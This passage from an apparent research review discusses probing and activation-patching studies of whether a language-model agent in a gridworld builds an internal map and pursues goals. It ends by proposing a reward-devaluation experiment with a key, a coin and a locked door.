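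On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors came from a vague picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is limited because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so many wrong moves would be right on a slightly incorrect map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed information the model was using.

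Interventions gave little evidence that the decoded map caused the model's behaviour. The researchers copied in activations from grids with the agent or goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect. The map may have been readable at one place while the model used information from another, as with the rhyme information at the line break in many language models.

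There appears to be no published test of a language-model agent using the kind of devaluation experiment Schulz and Scheuber describe. The studies of Sokoban agents, chess networks and robot policies described earlier did not include one either. Researchers could adapt the grid with a locked door. They would reward the model for collecting either a key or a coin, make one of them worthless in a separate phase, and then record which it collected first when both were in view. They could then test whether the model had learned more than where its usual routes lead by blocking the path to the more valuable object in a version where the model had to remember the layout.
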